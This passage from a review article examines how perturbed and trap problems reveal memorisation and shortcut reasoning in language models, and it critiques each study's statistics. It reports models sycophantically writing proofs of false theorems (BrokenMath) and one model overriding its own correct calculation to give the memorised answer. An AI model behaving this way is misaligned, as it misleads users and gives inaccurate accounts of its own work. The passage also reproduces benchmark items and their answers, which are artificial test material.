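| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 43.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 10.8 |

Huang and colleagues' headline result is that o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower on the hard versions than on the simple ones, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.9 points lower. Compared with the original problems, the drops are 15.8 and 14.3 points. The simple versions are the better baseline because they change only the surface of the problems. With either baseline, the drops are too large to be due to chance on 279 problems.

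All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current models. Newer models score close to the maximum on the source material. Gemini 3 Pro led Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for a widely used selection from MATH, with 96.4% in January 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

The clearest sign of memorised problems comes from a weak model's results on the original and simple versions. Huang and colleagues used problems from both the training and test parts of MATH. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the originals from the training part but only 5.2% of those from the test part. On the simple versions, it solved 7.3% and 7.8% respectively. The two parts therefore seem about equally hard for it, and its advantage on the training part disappeared once the details changed. o1-mini scored almost the same on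 the originals from both parts (93.9% and 94.8%), but it could still have memorised problems, since both parts have long been public and may be in its training data.

### What the errors show

The hard versions are also designed to need more mathematics. The instructions called for problems that require "deeper math understanding and harder problem-solving skills", and the annotators raised the degrees of polynomials, removed helpful symmetries and made numbers too large for trial and error. Harder problems should lower a model's score whether or not it relies on memory. The scores of weaker models also fit this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the hard versions was only a third of its score on the simple ones, while o1-mini's was more than four fifths.

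To look for memorisation more directly, Huang and colleagues focused on problems where a model failed the hard version but had solved the original or the simple version. They read 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. If they read 20 errors from each model, those percentages represent 8 and 5 errors, with 95% confidence intervals of about 22% to 61% and 11% to 47%. The intervals overlap too much to show which model was more prone to such errors.

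On 56 problems, o1-mini failed only the hard version. If memorisation caused 40% of those failures, it accounts for about 22 of them, or roughly 8 of the 16.5 points the model lost. The ends of the interval give a range of about 4 to 12 points.

What counts as memorisation is also open to argument. One original problem asks for all whole numbers n for which ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The only solution is 5. The hard version replaces the divisors 4 and 2 with 9 and 3, and asks for the smallest n. In a quarter of 20 attempts, o1-mini gave both 10 and 13 instead of just 10. Huang and colleagues count this as memorising the original's question. That is plausible, but 10 and 13 are exactly the solutions of the new equation, so the model solved the harder equation correctly but gave every solution instead of the smallest.

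Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the round-table problem, an example chosen to illustrate memorisation, 20 times. It was right half the time, and only 30% of its mistakes came from reducing the problem to the original.

A less subjective measure is how often a model's wrong answer to the hard version is the right answer to the original. Such answers made up 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors (15%) and less than 10% of errors in 15 of the 18 models. This measure misses cases where a model applies the old method to the new numbers and gets an answer that is right for neither version. Researchers can catch those cases only by working out that answer in advance.

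Examining a model's errors can show that some have a form that difficulty alone would not predict, but it cannot show why the model fell back on the familiar method. A student who cannot solve a harder problem may also write down the nearest solution they know, so difficulty can produce errors that look like memorisation. To separate the effects of memorisation and difficulty, researchers need to use a changed item that is no harder than the base item or measure its difficulty independently.

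### Showing the model the original solution

If models confuse the hard version of a problem with the original, they should do worse when the prompt includes the original and its solution. Huang and colleagues report that this can mislead models. With the original and its solution in the prompt, o1-mini solved 24 hard problems that it had failed before and failed 24 that it had solved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 57 and lost 27.

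But some answers would have changed on a second run anyway, as the repeated trials of the two examples show. Without rerunning the same prompt, nobody can tell how many of the losses the original solution caused. Overall, twelve of the 18 models did better on the hard versions with the original solution in the prompt, three did the same and three did worse. The original also helped more than a random solved problem from the same branch of mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.5% on the hard versions with the original and 40.9% with a random problem.

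The original solution helped much more on the simple versions, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 58.4% to 83.2%, as one would expect if the hard versions need something that solution does not provide.

### Changing a word in an easy problem

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the objection about difficulty by using problems so easy that the changed item needs no more mathematics than the base item. It has 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, about half of them mathematical and half logic or common-sense puzzles. Seventeen annotators collected classic puzzles and children's problems, then changed a key condition in each so that the solution needed a completely different idea. They were not allowed to change only the numbers, and each changed problem had to have a single reasonable answer. At least one of six moderators reviewed each pair.

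In one base item, a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water takes 8 hours to go downstream from A to B, with a current of 3 km/h. It covers 18 × 8 = 144 km and returns at 12 km/h, so the return takes 12 hours. In the changed item, the boat drifts for the 8 hours, so it covers only 3 × 8 = 24 km and the return takes 2 hours. The arithmetic is slightly easier, but OpenAI's o1 still added the boat's own speed and answered 12 hours. It made the same mistake when "floating" replaced "drifting", but accounted for the change when the problem used both words.

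Yan and colleagues gave every problem to each model five times, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The table shows average scores for some of the models, all from spring 2025 or earlier. The last column covers 32 changed items that have no solution.

| Model | Base items | Changed items | Changed items, with a warning | Changed items with no solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 3.1 |
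| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 31.9 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 | 10.6 |

Scores fell much further than in MATH-Perturb, even though the problems were much easier. Reasoning at length before answering gave little advantage on the changed items. o1 had the highest score, but DeepSeek-R1 scored below GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered without extended reasoning. The items without a solution explain only part of the drop. When they were excluded, o1 still scored only about 34% on the changed items and DeepSeek-R1 about 28%.

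A model might mistake the change for a typing error. Someone who asks when two cars driving away from each other will meet has probably written the wrong word, and a helpful assistant might answer the intended question. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding a warning that the problem was correct and should be taken literally. Scores on the changed items rose by 11 points for o1 but by less than 4 for DeepSeek-R1, and the average gap between base and changed items narrowed from 52 to 47 points. Unless the models ignored the warning, correcting supposed typing errors explains only a small part of the gap.

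The warning also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the base items from 81.9% to 44.4%, partly because the model began to interpret ordinary words too strictly. For example, when asked whether a coin game was fair, it answered that the problem had not defined "fair".

People fall for trick questions too, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, and a model may do badly only because it has had no warning that the questions are changed. To test this, they first showed the models five other changed items with answers. Scores rose by about 10 points on average for nine leading models, and o1 reached 43.9%, but most of the gap remained.

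The possibility that some items are faulty is harder to dismiss. One classic puzzle asks how four people, who need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to swim a river, can all cross within 17 minutes using one swimming ring that carries at most two. The classic solution sends the ring back and forth and takes exactly 17 minutes. In the changed item, the first three people can swim without the ring, so everyone can cross in 10 minutes with no return trips. Yan and colleagues say that o1 was "tricked" into the classic solution. But the changed item still asks how everyone can cross within 17 minutes, and the classic solution does so without breaking the new rules.

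The marking would not have caught this flaw, because Yan and colleagues told GPT-4o that the official answers were certainly correct and that it should not question them. They added this instruction because GPT-4o otherwise disputed the problems, which they saw as further evidence of recitation. Some of its objections may have been sound. One bad example does not show how many of the 158 pairs have the same flaw. The boat problem does not have it, but the size of the gap is less certain than it appears in the table.

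Models that scored higher on the base items tended to score higher on the changed ones (a correlation of 0.72), which also weakens the case for recitation. This pattern fits differences in general ability better than differences in memorisation, which should have raised scores on the base items while lowering them on the changed ones, as in the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues.

That opposite pattern appeared in a separate set of 57 pairs based on pictures, many of them famous optical illusions. GPT-4.5, o1 and GPT-4o scored highest on the base items (87% to 91%) and lowest on the changed items (15% to 19%). Yan and colleagues found that these models tended to name the illusion before answering, so they may have described the famous picture instead of the one they were given.

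### Taking a condition away

Deleting a fact needed for the solution makes every method fail, so the correct response is to say that the problem has no definite answer. *CogMath* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this and eight other checks to each problem in GSM8K and the MATH test set. GPT-4 wrote the altered problems and reviewed them using a second prompt.

In the original problem, Ali has $21 and Leila gives him half of her $100, so he ends up with $71. In the altered version, Ali has some money and Leila gives him half of hers, with no amounts given. A model that still answers $71 cannot have calculated it from the text. The original answer is therefore stronger evidence of memory here than in MATH-Perturb, where a model can reach it through a mistake in reasoning.

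Liu and colleagues counted a model as passing an altered problem whenever it did not give the original answer, so 100% minus the pass rate is the share of altered problems for which the model still gave the original answer.

| Model | GSM8K originals solved | Original answer repeated | MATH originals solved | Original answer repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.4% | 34.3% | 75.8% | 40.4% |
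| GPT-3.5 | 83.8% | 27.2% | 48.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92.2% | 1.5% | 61.5% | 23.6% |

GPT-4 gave the original answer to about a third of the GSM8K problems that were missing a condition. Some of these answers may be legitimate, because a reader can sometimes infer the missing fact or reach the answer without it, particularly in MATH. But Gemini 1.5 Flash solved almost as many of the original GSM8K problems as GPT-4 and hardly ever gave the original answers to the altered versions, so a reader could not have inferred the original answer from most of the altered problems alone.

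The pass rates are a poor measure of understanding. A model passes if it invents a price and calculates with it, as long as the result differs from the original answer, and a weak model can pass by making a mistake. GPT-3.5 passed more often than GPT-4 on both collections. The rates also varied with the prompt, and adding a solved example of the same check raised Gemini's share of original answers on GSM8K from 1.5% to 14.1% but lowered GPT-4's from 34.3% to 24.6%.

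Another of the nine checks scrambles the words within each clause and again counts the original answer as a failure. Here, giving that answer is weaker evidence of memorisation, since all the numbers are still there. A patient reader can still work out $71 from Liu and colleagues' example, which begins "$21 Ali had half of $100 him Leila".

A third check changes a definition so that the familiar method gives a wrong answer and the problem has a new correct one. For example, if "half" is defined as one third, Ali ends up with about $54.33. GPT-4 answered 79.2% of such GSM8K problems correctly and 61.1% of those from MATH. This check exposed the main weakness of DeepSeek-R1, which solved 98.2% of the original MATH problems but passed the check on only 61.7% of the ones it had solved.

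Liu and colleagues credit a model with solving a problem only if it passes all nine checks, and on that basis they conclude that scores overestimate models' abilities by 30–40%. Much of that figure follows from requiring a model to pass every check. A model that passed each check 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all nine on 63% of problems.

Unsolvable problems remained difficult for some models still in use in 2026. In *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a set of altered school problems in Bangla, the hardest category was "critical thinking", a label that the earlier English test GSM-Plus used for problems with missing information. Scores in this category ranged from 6.6% for Qwen3-32B to 31.8% for Llama-3.3-70B, although the best model scored 89.8% on problems that were only reworded. These are open models from 2024 and 2025, and the use of Bangla may have made the problems harder.

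### Asking for a proof of something false

A problem with a missing condition is vague, so a model may reasonably fill the gap, whereas a false theorem is precise and a correct response has to reject it. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, built 504 false theorems from 2025 mathematics competitions. They gave each problem and its solution to GPT-5-mini, which wrote a plausible version that contradicted the solution. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined the wording and discarded versions that were meaningless or too obviously false.

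One example in the instructions to GPT-5-mini uses the equation 7ˣ + 13ʸ = 2ᶻ, whose only solution in natural numbers is x = 3, y = 2 and z = 9 (343 + 169 = 512). In the false version, the task is to prove that there are at least two solutions. Changes to the competition problems were just as small. In a USA Mathematical Olympiad problem, the task is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the false version changes this to proving that it has none.

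Petrov and colleagues measured sycophancy, which they define as going along with the false statement and writing a supposed proof of it. GPT-5-mini classified the responses and agreed with human labels in 95% of 250 cases. The table gives the sycophancy rate for all 504 problems. For the 321 that were originally proof problems, it also gives separate rates according to whether the model could prove the original theorem. An automated judge, which can make mistakes, decided which original proofs were valid.

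| Model | All false statements | Original proved | Original not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 33.3% | 56.4% |
| Grok 4 | 43.4% | 41.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 46.6% | 37.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 70.9% |

The split partly separates difficulty from habit. Refuting the claim about 7ˣ + 13ʸ = 2ᶻ means showing that there is no second solution, which is as hard as the original problem. Most models did try to prove false statements much more often when they could not solve the original. But GPT-5 also tried to prove 21.5% of the false statements whose true counterparts it could prove, even though it had shown that it could do the mathematics needed to find the error.

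Memory of the particular problems is unlikely to be the cause, because the competitions took place after most of the models' training data ended. The models are following a more general heuristic. The words "show that" nearly always introduce a true statement, so a model can learn to start a proof without checking whether the statement is true. Training models to please their users could have the same effect.

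DeepSeek-V3.1 improved by 34.1 points when the prompt told it to check the statement first, which suggests that it had often missed the error because it didn't look for it, rather than because it couldn't understand it. Across the models, much of the gain came from responses that solved the correct problem without telling the user that the statement was false. Further training on examples, 90% of them about false statements, helped much less, reducing the rate for a small Qwen model from 55.6% to 51.0%.

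A sycophancy rate has the same weakness as any score on one member of a pair, because a model that rejected every theorem would have a perfect rate of zero. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a later test called BrokenArXiv and addresses this weakness by asking models to judge both the true and the false version of 56 statements from March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview correctly judged 81.3% of the true statements and 60.7% of the false ones, with margins of error of about 10 and 13 points. It could clearly tell the versions apart to some extent, since it called only 39.3% of the false statements true. It also tended to accept statements whether or not they were true, as did the other two models tested.

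Letting models criticise and revise their own proofs up to twice sometimes stopped them from giving an invalid proof, but it did not reliably lead them to conclude that no proof existed. Manual inspection showed that they mainly tried to repair the faulty argument without questioning whether the statement was true.

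## Trap items with the wrong answer computed in advance

If a model writes a proof of a false theorem, it has accepted something false, but a wrong number could come from an arithmetic slip, a misread question or a misapplied method. For MATH-Perturb, Huang and colleagues had to read the models' working and sort the errors by hand to find their causes. Trap items let researchers automate much of this sorting. Before testing any model, they compute the answer that the heuristic would give and store it beside the correct one.

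A simple trap item in the limit family is to find the behaviour of (sin x − x + x³/5)/x⁵ as x approaches 0. The expression grows without bound because the x³ terms leave x³/30 in the numerator. In the familiar problem, which has x³/6 instead of x³/5, these terms cancel and the limit is 1/120, the coefficient of x⁵ in the expansion of sin x. A model that carries over this cancellation without checking it will answer 1/120. A model that checks and finds the x³/30, but then mishandles the powers of x, might answer 1/30, which is also wrong.

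The capture rate is the share of runs that return the precomputed wrong answer. If many runs fail but few return that answer, the cause is more likely to be difficulty or carelessness than the heuristic being tested.

### One changed detail in a weather problem

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to atmospheric science in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. They collected 436 textbook problems, which models answer by writing a short Python program. The researchers run the program, so the computer does the arithmetic. They then made 67 traps, each from a different parent problem, by changing one detail so that the parent's usual method gives a particular wrong answer.

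In one parent problem, the air gets 5 °C warmer for every 100 km travelled east, and an "east wind" blows at 20 m/s. An east wind comes from the east, so it brings warmer air and the temperature rises by 0.001 °C per second. The trap item changes this to an "eastward wind", which blows towards the east and brings colder air. The correct answer is now −0.001 °C per second, and the stored wrong answer is the parent problem's +0.001.

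Ran and colleagues store each shortcut as a program, along with the numbers it returns. They count a run as captured only if every number in its answer is within 2% of the corresponding number from the shortcut. One trap describes winds at 80°N and asks for three quantities, which measure how the air spreads, spins and deforms. Formulas for a flat surface give 0, 10 and 10, but the correct values, which account for the Earth's curvature, are −17.8, 27.8 and 19.44. Several mistakes could give zero for the first quantity, so a match on all three is better evidence that the model used the flat-surface formulas.

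The precomputed wrong answer needs as much checking as the correct one. One table in the paper lists the shortcut's answer as three zeros, although its formulas give 0, 10 and 10. A scoring program that used the misprinted values would have missed every run in which the model took the shortcut.

Each trap also had to have only one defensible answer and contain all the information needed to find it. The shortcut's answer had to differ from the correct one by at least 13%, so that it fell well outside the 5% error allowed in marking. A frontier model had to be able to solve the trap, and a person then checked the physics.

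### How often the stored answer appeared

Ran and colleagues tested five models, four of them both with and without a reasoning mode. Each of these nine configurations was run three times on each trap, for a total of 27 runs per trap. The table gives the results for five traps that the researchers describe in detail.

| Changed detail | Correct | Captured | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
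| Two colliding balls are large compared with the gap between them | 5 | 18 | 4 |
| The winds are at 80°N on a spherical Earth | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| "Eastward wind" replaces "east wind" | 19 | 8 | 0 |
| The heat flux is an average, not the surface value | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| The question asks for absolute velocity, not velocity relative to the ground | 12 | 4 | 11 |

The capture rates range from 15% to 67% of runs. Of the 75 wrong answers, 48 (64%) matched the stored shortcut. Ran and colleagues selected these traps as illustrations, so the rate across all 67 traps may be lower.

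The first trap is to calculate how fast two balls must roll towards each other to just miss, given that the Earth's rotation deflects them slightly. If S is the distance between their centres, d their diameter and f the strength of the rotation effect, the usual method, which assumes that the balls pass each other at the midpoint, gives a speed of fS²/(4d). The exact answer is f(S² − d²)/(4d). For balls 4 cm wide and 10 m apart, the two formulas differ by less than 0.002%. In the trap the centres are only 8 cm apart, so S = 2d and the usual method gives a speed one third too high. Seven of the nine configurations returned that speed at least once.

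The exact method is harder than the usual one, which may explain why the models failed but does not by itself explain why 18 of the 22 wrong answers agree. On a difficult problem about cloud droplets in the main collection, 36 of 48 runs failed and no non-zero wrong answer occurred twice. However, as with the errors in MATH-Perturb, a captured run can't show why the model used the familiar method. The wind trap gives clearer evidence on this, since the trap and its parent need the same multiplication.

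In the heat-flux trap, the changed detail was that the number was an average over the whole layer. One of GPT-5.5's programs correctly labelled it as an average in a comment, but then put it into a formula that needs the value at the surface.

The next table covers all 67 traps. The last column gives the Trap Gap, Ran and colleagues' term for the share of traps a configuration failed among those whose parent it had solved.

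| Configuration | Parents solved | Traps solved | Trap Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 98.0% | 96.0% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 97.0% | 96.5% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, reasoning | 90.5% | 87.1% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.5% | 88.6% | 7% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, reasoning | 88.1% | 82.1% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 81.6% | 72.6% | 21% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 83.1% | 73.1% | 21% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, reasoning | 85.1% | 64.7% | 29% |
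| Qwen-3.5-9B | 66.7% | 57.2% | 36% |

Unfamiliar numbers or wording are unlikely to explain these gaps. When the researchers changed only the numbers or only the wording of the main problems, none of 16 configurations scored significantly differently, although the test could have missed a difference of about two points.

General unreliability is a more serious rival explanation. Ran and colleagues intended the Trap Gap to rule it out by counting only traps whose parent the model had solved. But the weakest configuration solved 57.2% of all traps, so its gap would have been about 43% even if solving a parent had no effect on its chance of solving the trap. Its actual gap was 36%, which is not much smaller. It must also have solved over 40% of the traps whose parents it failed. For weak models, capture rates are therefore better evidence of a heuristic than the Trap Gap.

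### Selection at the top

Requiring that a frontier model can solve each trap protects against faulty items, but it also inflates frontier models' scores. Suppose a researcher writes 100 sound traps and the checking model solves 80. Discarding the 20 it failed leaves a set on which it will score close to 100%, even if those 20 misled it easily. Other strong models' scores also rise if they tend to fail the same items.

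Ran and colleagues acknowledge this bias and treat the best models' 3% gap as a lower bound. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, also proposed 62 of the 67 traps. The bias does not explain why weaker models do worse or why reasoning helps, since both patterns also appear within model families that were not used to make the traps.

Algebraic traps can be checked by exact calculation, so nobody needs to ask a model whether the item is fair. For example, an exact series calculation shows that the limit with x³/5 diverges.

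### Circuits with unexpected signs

Without a stored wrong answer, someone has to judge each error. *CircuChain* (Ravishankara, 2026) tested five models on 50 electrical circuits, each solved by two standard methods. The instructions fix a convention, such as counting current as positive when it flows clockwise. In control circuits, the current mostly flows as a textbook reader would expect. In many trap circuits, the voltage sources make it flow the other way, so the correct answer is negative. Other trap circuits use extreme resistances that make rough simplifications fail.

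The table shows the percentage of correct answers for 52 control tasks and 48 trap tasks, and two kinds of error as a percentage of all 100 tasks.

| Model | Control | Trap | Wrong sign or method | Wrong physics, arithmetic or invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.2 | 62.5 | 34 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.5 | 68.8 | 7 | 28 |
| o4-mini | 57.7 | 56.2 | 31 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 4.2 | 1 | 89 |
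| GPT-4o mini | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1 | 96 |

For the three strongest models, the margin of error on the difference between control and trap scores is nearly 20 points, so none of them did measurably worse on the traps. Ravishankara concludes from the errors that strong models may override an explicit convention with the one they know from training. GPT-5's results only weakly support this, because although all 34 of its failures were classed as "wrong sign or method", 16 were on control circuits, where the expected direction of current should have caused no conflict.

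GPT-5 also sorted the errors, including its own. A second model that checked 50 of them agreed on the exact category 72% of the time and on the two broad groups 80%. A program could have done part of this work more reliably. If the correct currents are −2 and −3 amperes, a model that reverses the convention will answer 2 and 3, and a program can store that pair in advance.

### Traps aimed at one strategy

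Balter and colleagues made 30 multiplication traps, each aimed at a weakness of one strategy. Some look suited to rounding but need an awkward correction. Others test whether a model that splits numbers into parts will lose a part, and the rest target column multiplication.

As in their test of least-work methods, they measured two Qwen models' preferences among descriptions of the strategies, not their final answers. A neutral opening was the fourth option, so an even split would give each 25%. Both models shifted towards rounding on the traps that made it look tempting. The smaller model's share for rounding rose from 26.5% on problems suited to rounding to 34.5% on the traps, and the larger model's rose from 12.4% to 15.6%.

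Stored answers could show whether the models then made the predicted mistake. Splitting 47 × 36 into (40 + 7) × (30 + 6) gives four products, 1,200, 240, 210 and 42, which add up to 1,692. Each omission gives a different wrong answer. A model that leaves out the 240 will answer 1,452, one that leaves out the 210 will answer 1,482, and one that multiplies only tens by tens and ones by ones will answer 1,242.

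In a separate experiment, Balter and colleagues trained the models on worked examples of a single strategy and looked for such omissions. The training mostly made the models worse, but omitted products accounted for only 12 of the smaller model's 113 new errors and 8 of the larger model's 117.

### Planting a shortcut and then breaking it

All these traps depend on a guess about which shortcut a model learnt during training. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this guess by planting the shortcut themselves. They trained small models (about 11 million parameters) to evaluate nested expressions in which only the last digit of each result counts.

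In one experiment, the model must work out a digit z, raise it to the fourth power and add a number Y, using modular arithmetic. During training, the researchers always chose Y so that the final answer was z again. If z is 3, for example, its fourth power is 81, which counts as 1, and Y is 2, so the answer is 3. A model can therefore get every training problem right by copying z. At test time, the researchers chose Y freely. If z is 3 and Y is 5, the correct answer is 6, but a model that copies z will still answer 3.

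The model scored 100% on new problems like those it was trained on. Once the researchers broke the link, it answered only 7.0% correctly and gave the copied digit 92.7% of the time. Across six such experiments, each with 300 test expressions, scores fell from nearly 100% to 0.3–14.7%, and 69.7–99.3% of answers matched the planted shortcut.

A second type of model solved each part of the calculation separately and could not see the digits or positions the shortcut depended on. It scored 86% to 99.7% on the same tests, so the new problems were not simply too hard. These experiments confirm that a stored answer can reveal a shortcut that an ordinary test would miss, but they can't show how often large language models learn such shortcuts from ordinary text.

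### When a match misleads

A shortcut sometimes gives the right answer by coincidence. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studied 20,964 pupils' answers to 15 mathematics questions. In 343 cases the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong, and two questions accounted for 71% of them. One was (−8) − (−5). Some pupils subtracted 5 from 8 and added a minus sign "since there are negatives", which gives the correct answer, −3. The same rule fails on (−5) − (−8), which is 3. Imran and Bulathwela recommend testing known errors against the chosen numbers and changing the numbers if an error gives the right answer.

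A wrong answer can also match the stored one by chance. This is unlikely when three decimal numbers must agree, but a random digit matches one time in ten. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the answer was true or false, so every wrong answer matched the shortcut's answer. The match rate of 90.3% was far above the 50% expected from guessing, but it gave no information beyond the accuracy of 9.7%.

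*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic, counts how often models give the answer that ordinary arithmetic would, and compares that rate with a chance baseline. Formatting can distort such counts. For one model, ordinary answers were most common when unreadable answers had fallen from 64.0% to 22.4%, so part of the rise may only reflect that more answers could be read.

Two heuristics may also lead to the same wrong answer. In the limit trap, a model could reach 1/120 by assuming cancellation, by applying L'Hôpital's rule five times, or by reproducing the memorised answer to the textbook problem. The first two always give the coefficient of x⁵, so no choice of numbers can separate them, but both skip the same check. Changing the numbers does separate them from memorisation. For (sin 2x − 2x + 5x³/3)/x⁵, assuming cancellation gives 4/15, while reproducing the memorised textbook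 answer still gives 1/120.

A model may give the predicted wrong answer deliberately. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) asked models to imitate people on questions with a tempting wrong answer. On one test, people gave the tempting answer 41.1% of the time and made other errors 22.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer 25.5% of the time. Most of these errors disappeared when its reasoning mode was turned off, so they may have been part of the imitation.

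A model's final answer may also differ from the one it reached first. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites problems so that a different quantity must be found, and counts how often models still give the original answer. In one example, a model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, then wrote that a length cannot be negative and gave 100 − |−1| = 20. That expression equals 99, and 20 was the answer to the original problem. A capture rate would include this run even though the model had already solved the new problem.

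Conversely, a model can start with the shortcut, notice the mistake and correct it. Two studies suggest that models can't be relied on to do this. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that after an early wrong assumption, later steps tend to build on it instead of revising it. According to *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the checks models make after a first answer mostly repeat the earlier reasoning. Researchers who have the full working can record whether the stored answer appears at any point, as well as whether it is the final one. This would distinguish models that avoid the trap from the start from those that fall into it and recover.

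## Pairs from logic and complexity theory

Storing the wrong answer in advance gains nothing when the question is yes-or-no, so the evidence has to come from how a model answers both members of a pair. Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the whole formula true, supplies such pairs in any number, and a program can check every answer exactly. Each formula consists of clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins a few literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. These two formulas differ in one literal:

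- Satisfiable: (a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b or c) and (b or not c)
- Unsatisfiable: (a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b or c) and (not b or not c)

In both formulas, b must be true. If b were false, (a or b) would require a to be true and (not a or b) would require it to be false. Since b is true, (not b or c) requires c to be true. Setting b and c to true also satisfies the last clause of the satisfiable formula, with either value for a. The last clause of the unsatisfiable formula requires b or c to be false, so no assignment satisfies that formula.

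### A bias towards "satisfiable"

In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen gave GPT-5 and other models random formulas with 75 variables and three literals per clause (3-SAT). Large random 3-SAT formulas are nearly all satisfiable when their density, the number of clauses per variable, is well below about 4.26, and nearly all unsatisfiable when it is well above. Most of the models answered "satisfiable" whatever the density, so their accuracy was close to 100% at a density of 3.5 and close to zero at 5 and above. The same model could therefore get almost any score, depending on the densities tested.

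The bias also appears when the formulas are turned into word puzzles. In *SATBench* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini solved 78.0% of all the hard puzzles but 65.0% of the hard unsatisfiable ones. If the two kinds were equally common, it solved about 91% of the hard satisfiable ones.

A model's bias towards answering "satisfiable" need not come from memorisation. One working assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but proving that it is unsatisfiable means ruling out every assignment. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), a study of models' written reasoning, uses satisfiability partly because the two cases make different demands on the solver. A model that searches for a while and then guesses "satisfiable" would show the same bias as one that has learnt that puzzles usually have solutions.

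### Three edits, in order

Zhang and colleagues removed the influence of density by giving each unsatisfiable formula a satisfiable near-copy. They collected random unsatisfiable formulas with densities from 3.5 to 4.0, then tried these edits in order until the solver MiniSat found an assignment that worked:

1. Flip one literal in a randomly chosen clause, from x to not x or the reverse.
2. Replace one literal with a different variable.
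3. Delete one clause.

The procedure gave them 70 pairs for each number of variables.

The satisfiable formula in such a pair has unusually few solutions. If the two formulas differ in only one clause, every solution must violate the unsatisfiable formula's version of that clause, because it satisfies all the clauses they share. A three-literal clause is violated only when all three literals are false, so every solution gives those three variables the same values, and at most one assignment in eight can be a solution. In the example above, every solution violates (not b or not c), so b and c must both be true. A model that handles ordinary satisfiable formulas may still fail on the satisfiable formulas in these pairs.

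Deleting a clause leaves a cue, because the satisfiable member of the pair is one clause shorter. A model that sees one formula at a time cannot compare the two lengths, but a model trained on such pairs could learn the pattern. With 50 variables, the six densities in the study give 175 to 200 clauses in steps of five, so a formula with 179 clauses would have to be satisfiable. Replacing the deleted clause with one that the new solution satisfies would keep the count the same.

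### Bounds on the pair score

Zhang and colleagues call their measure the Accurate Differentiation Rate. It is the pair score under another name, and a model's separate scores on the two halves of the test limit what it can be. Let r₁ be the share of satisfiable members that a model gets right and r₂ the share of unsatisfiable members. A pair counts only if both answers are right, so the pair score cannot exceed the smaller of r₁ and r₂. The model errs on a share 1 − r₁ of the satisfiable members and 1 − r₂ of the unsatisfiable ones. Even if all these errors fall in different pairs, they spoil at most (1 − r₁) + (1 − r₂) of the pairs, which leaves at least r₁ + r₂ − 1. Therefore

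max(0, r₁ + r₂ − 1) ≤ pair score ≤ min(r₁, r₂).

Accuracy is the average of r₁ and r₂, so it is never below the pair score. If a model's successes on the two members are independent, the pair score is r₁ × r₂.

| Solver | r₁ | r₂ | Accuracy | Bounds | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "satisfiable" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Flips a fair coin for each formula | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0–50% | 25% |
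| Answers "satisfiable" at random 72% of the time | 72% | 28% | 50% | 0–28% | 20% |
| GPT-5 on pairs of graph-colouring problems | 76% | 78% | 77% | 54–76% | 60% |

Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50% whatever its bias, but its pair score is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of answering "satisfiable", which is at most 25%. The models without a reasoning mode whose pair scores fell below 20% at 25 variables therefore did no better than random guessing that picks one answer about 72% of the time.

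The last row of the table comes from a small extra experiment. GPT-5's pair score of 60% is about what independent errors would produce, since 76% × 78% is 59%. Zhang and colleagues instead took the difference between 77% and 60% as a sign that ordinary measures overstate reasoning ability.

### Results by size

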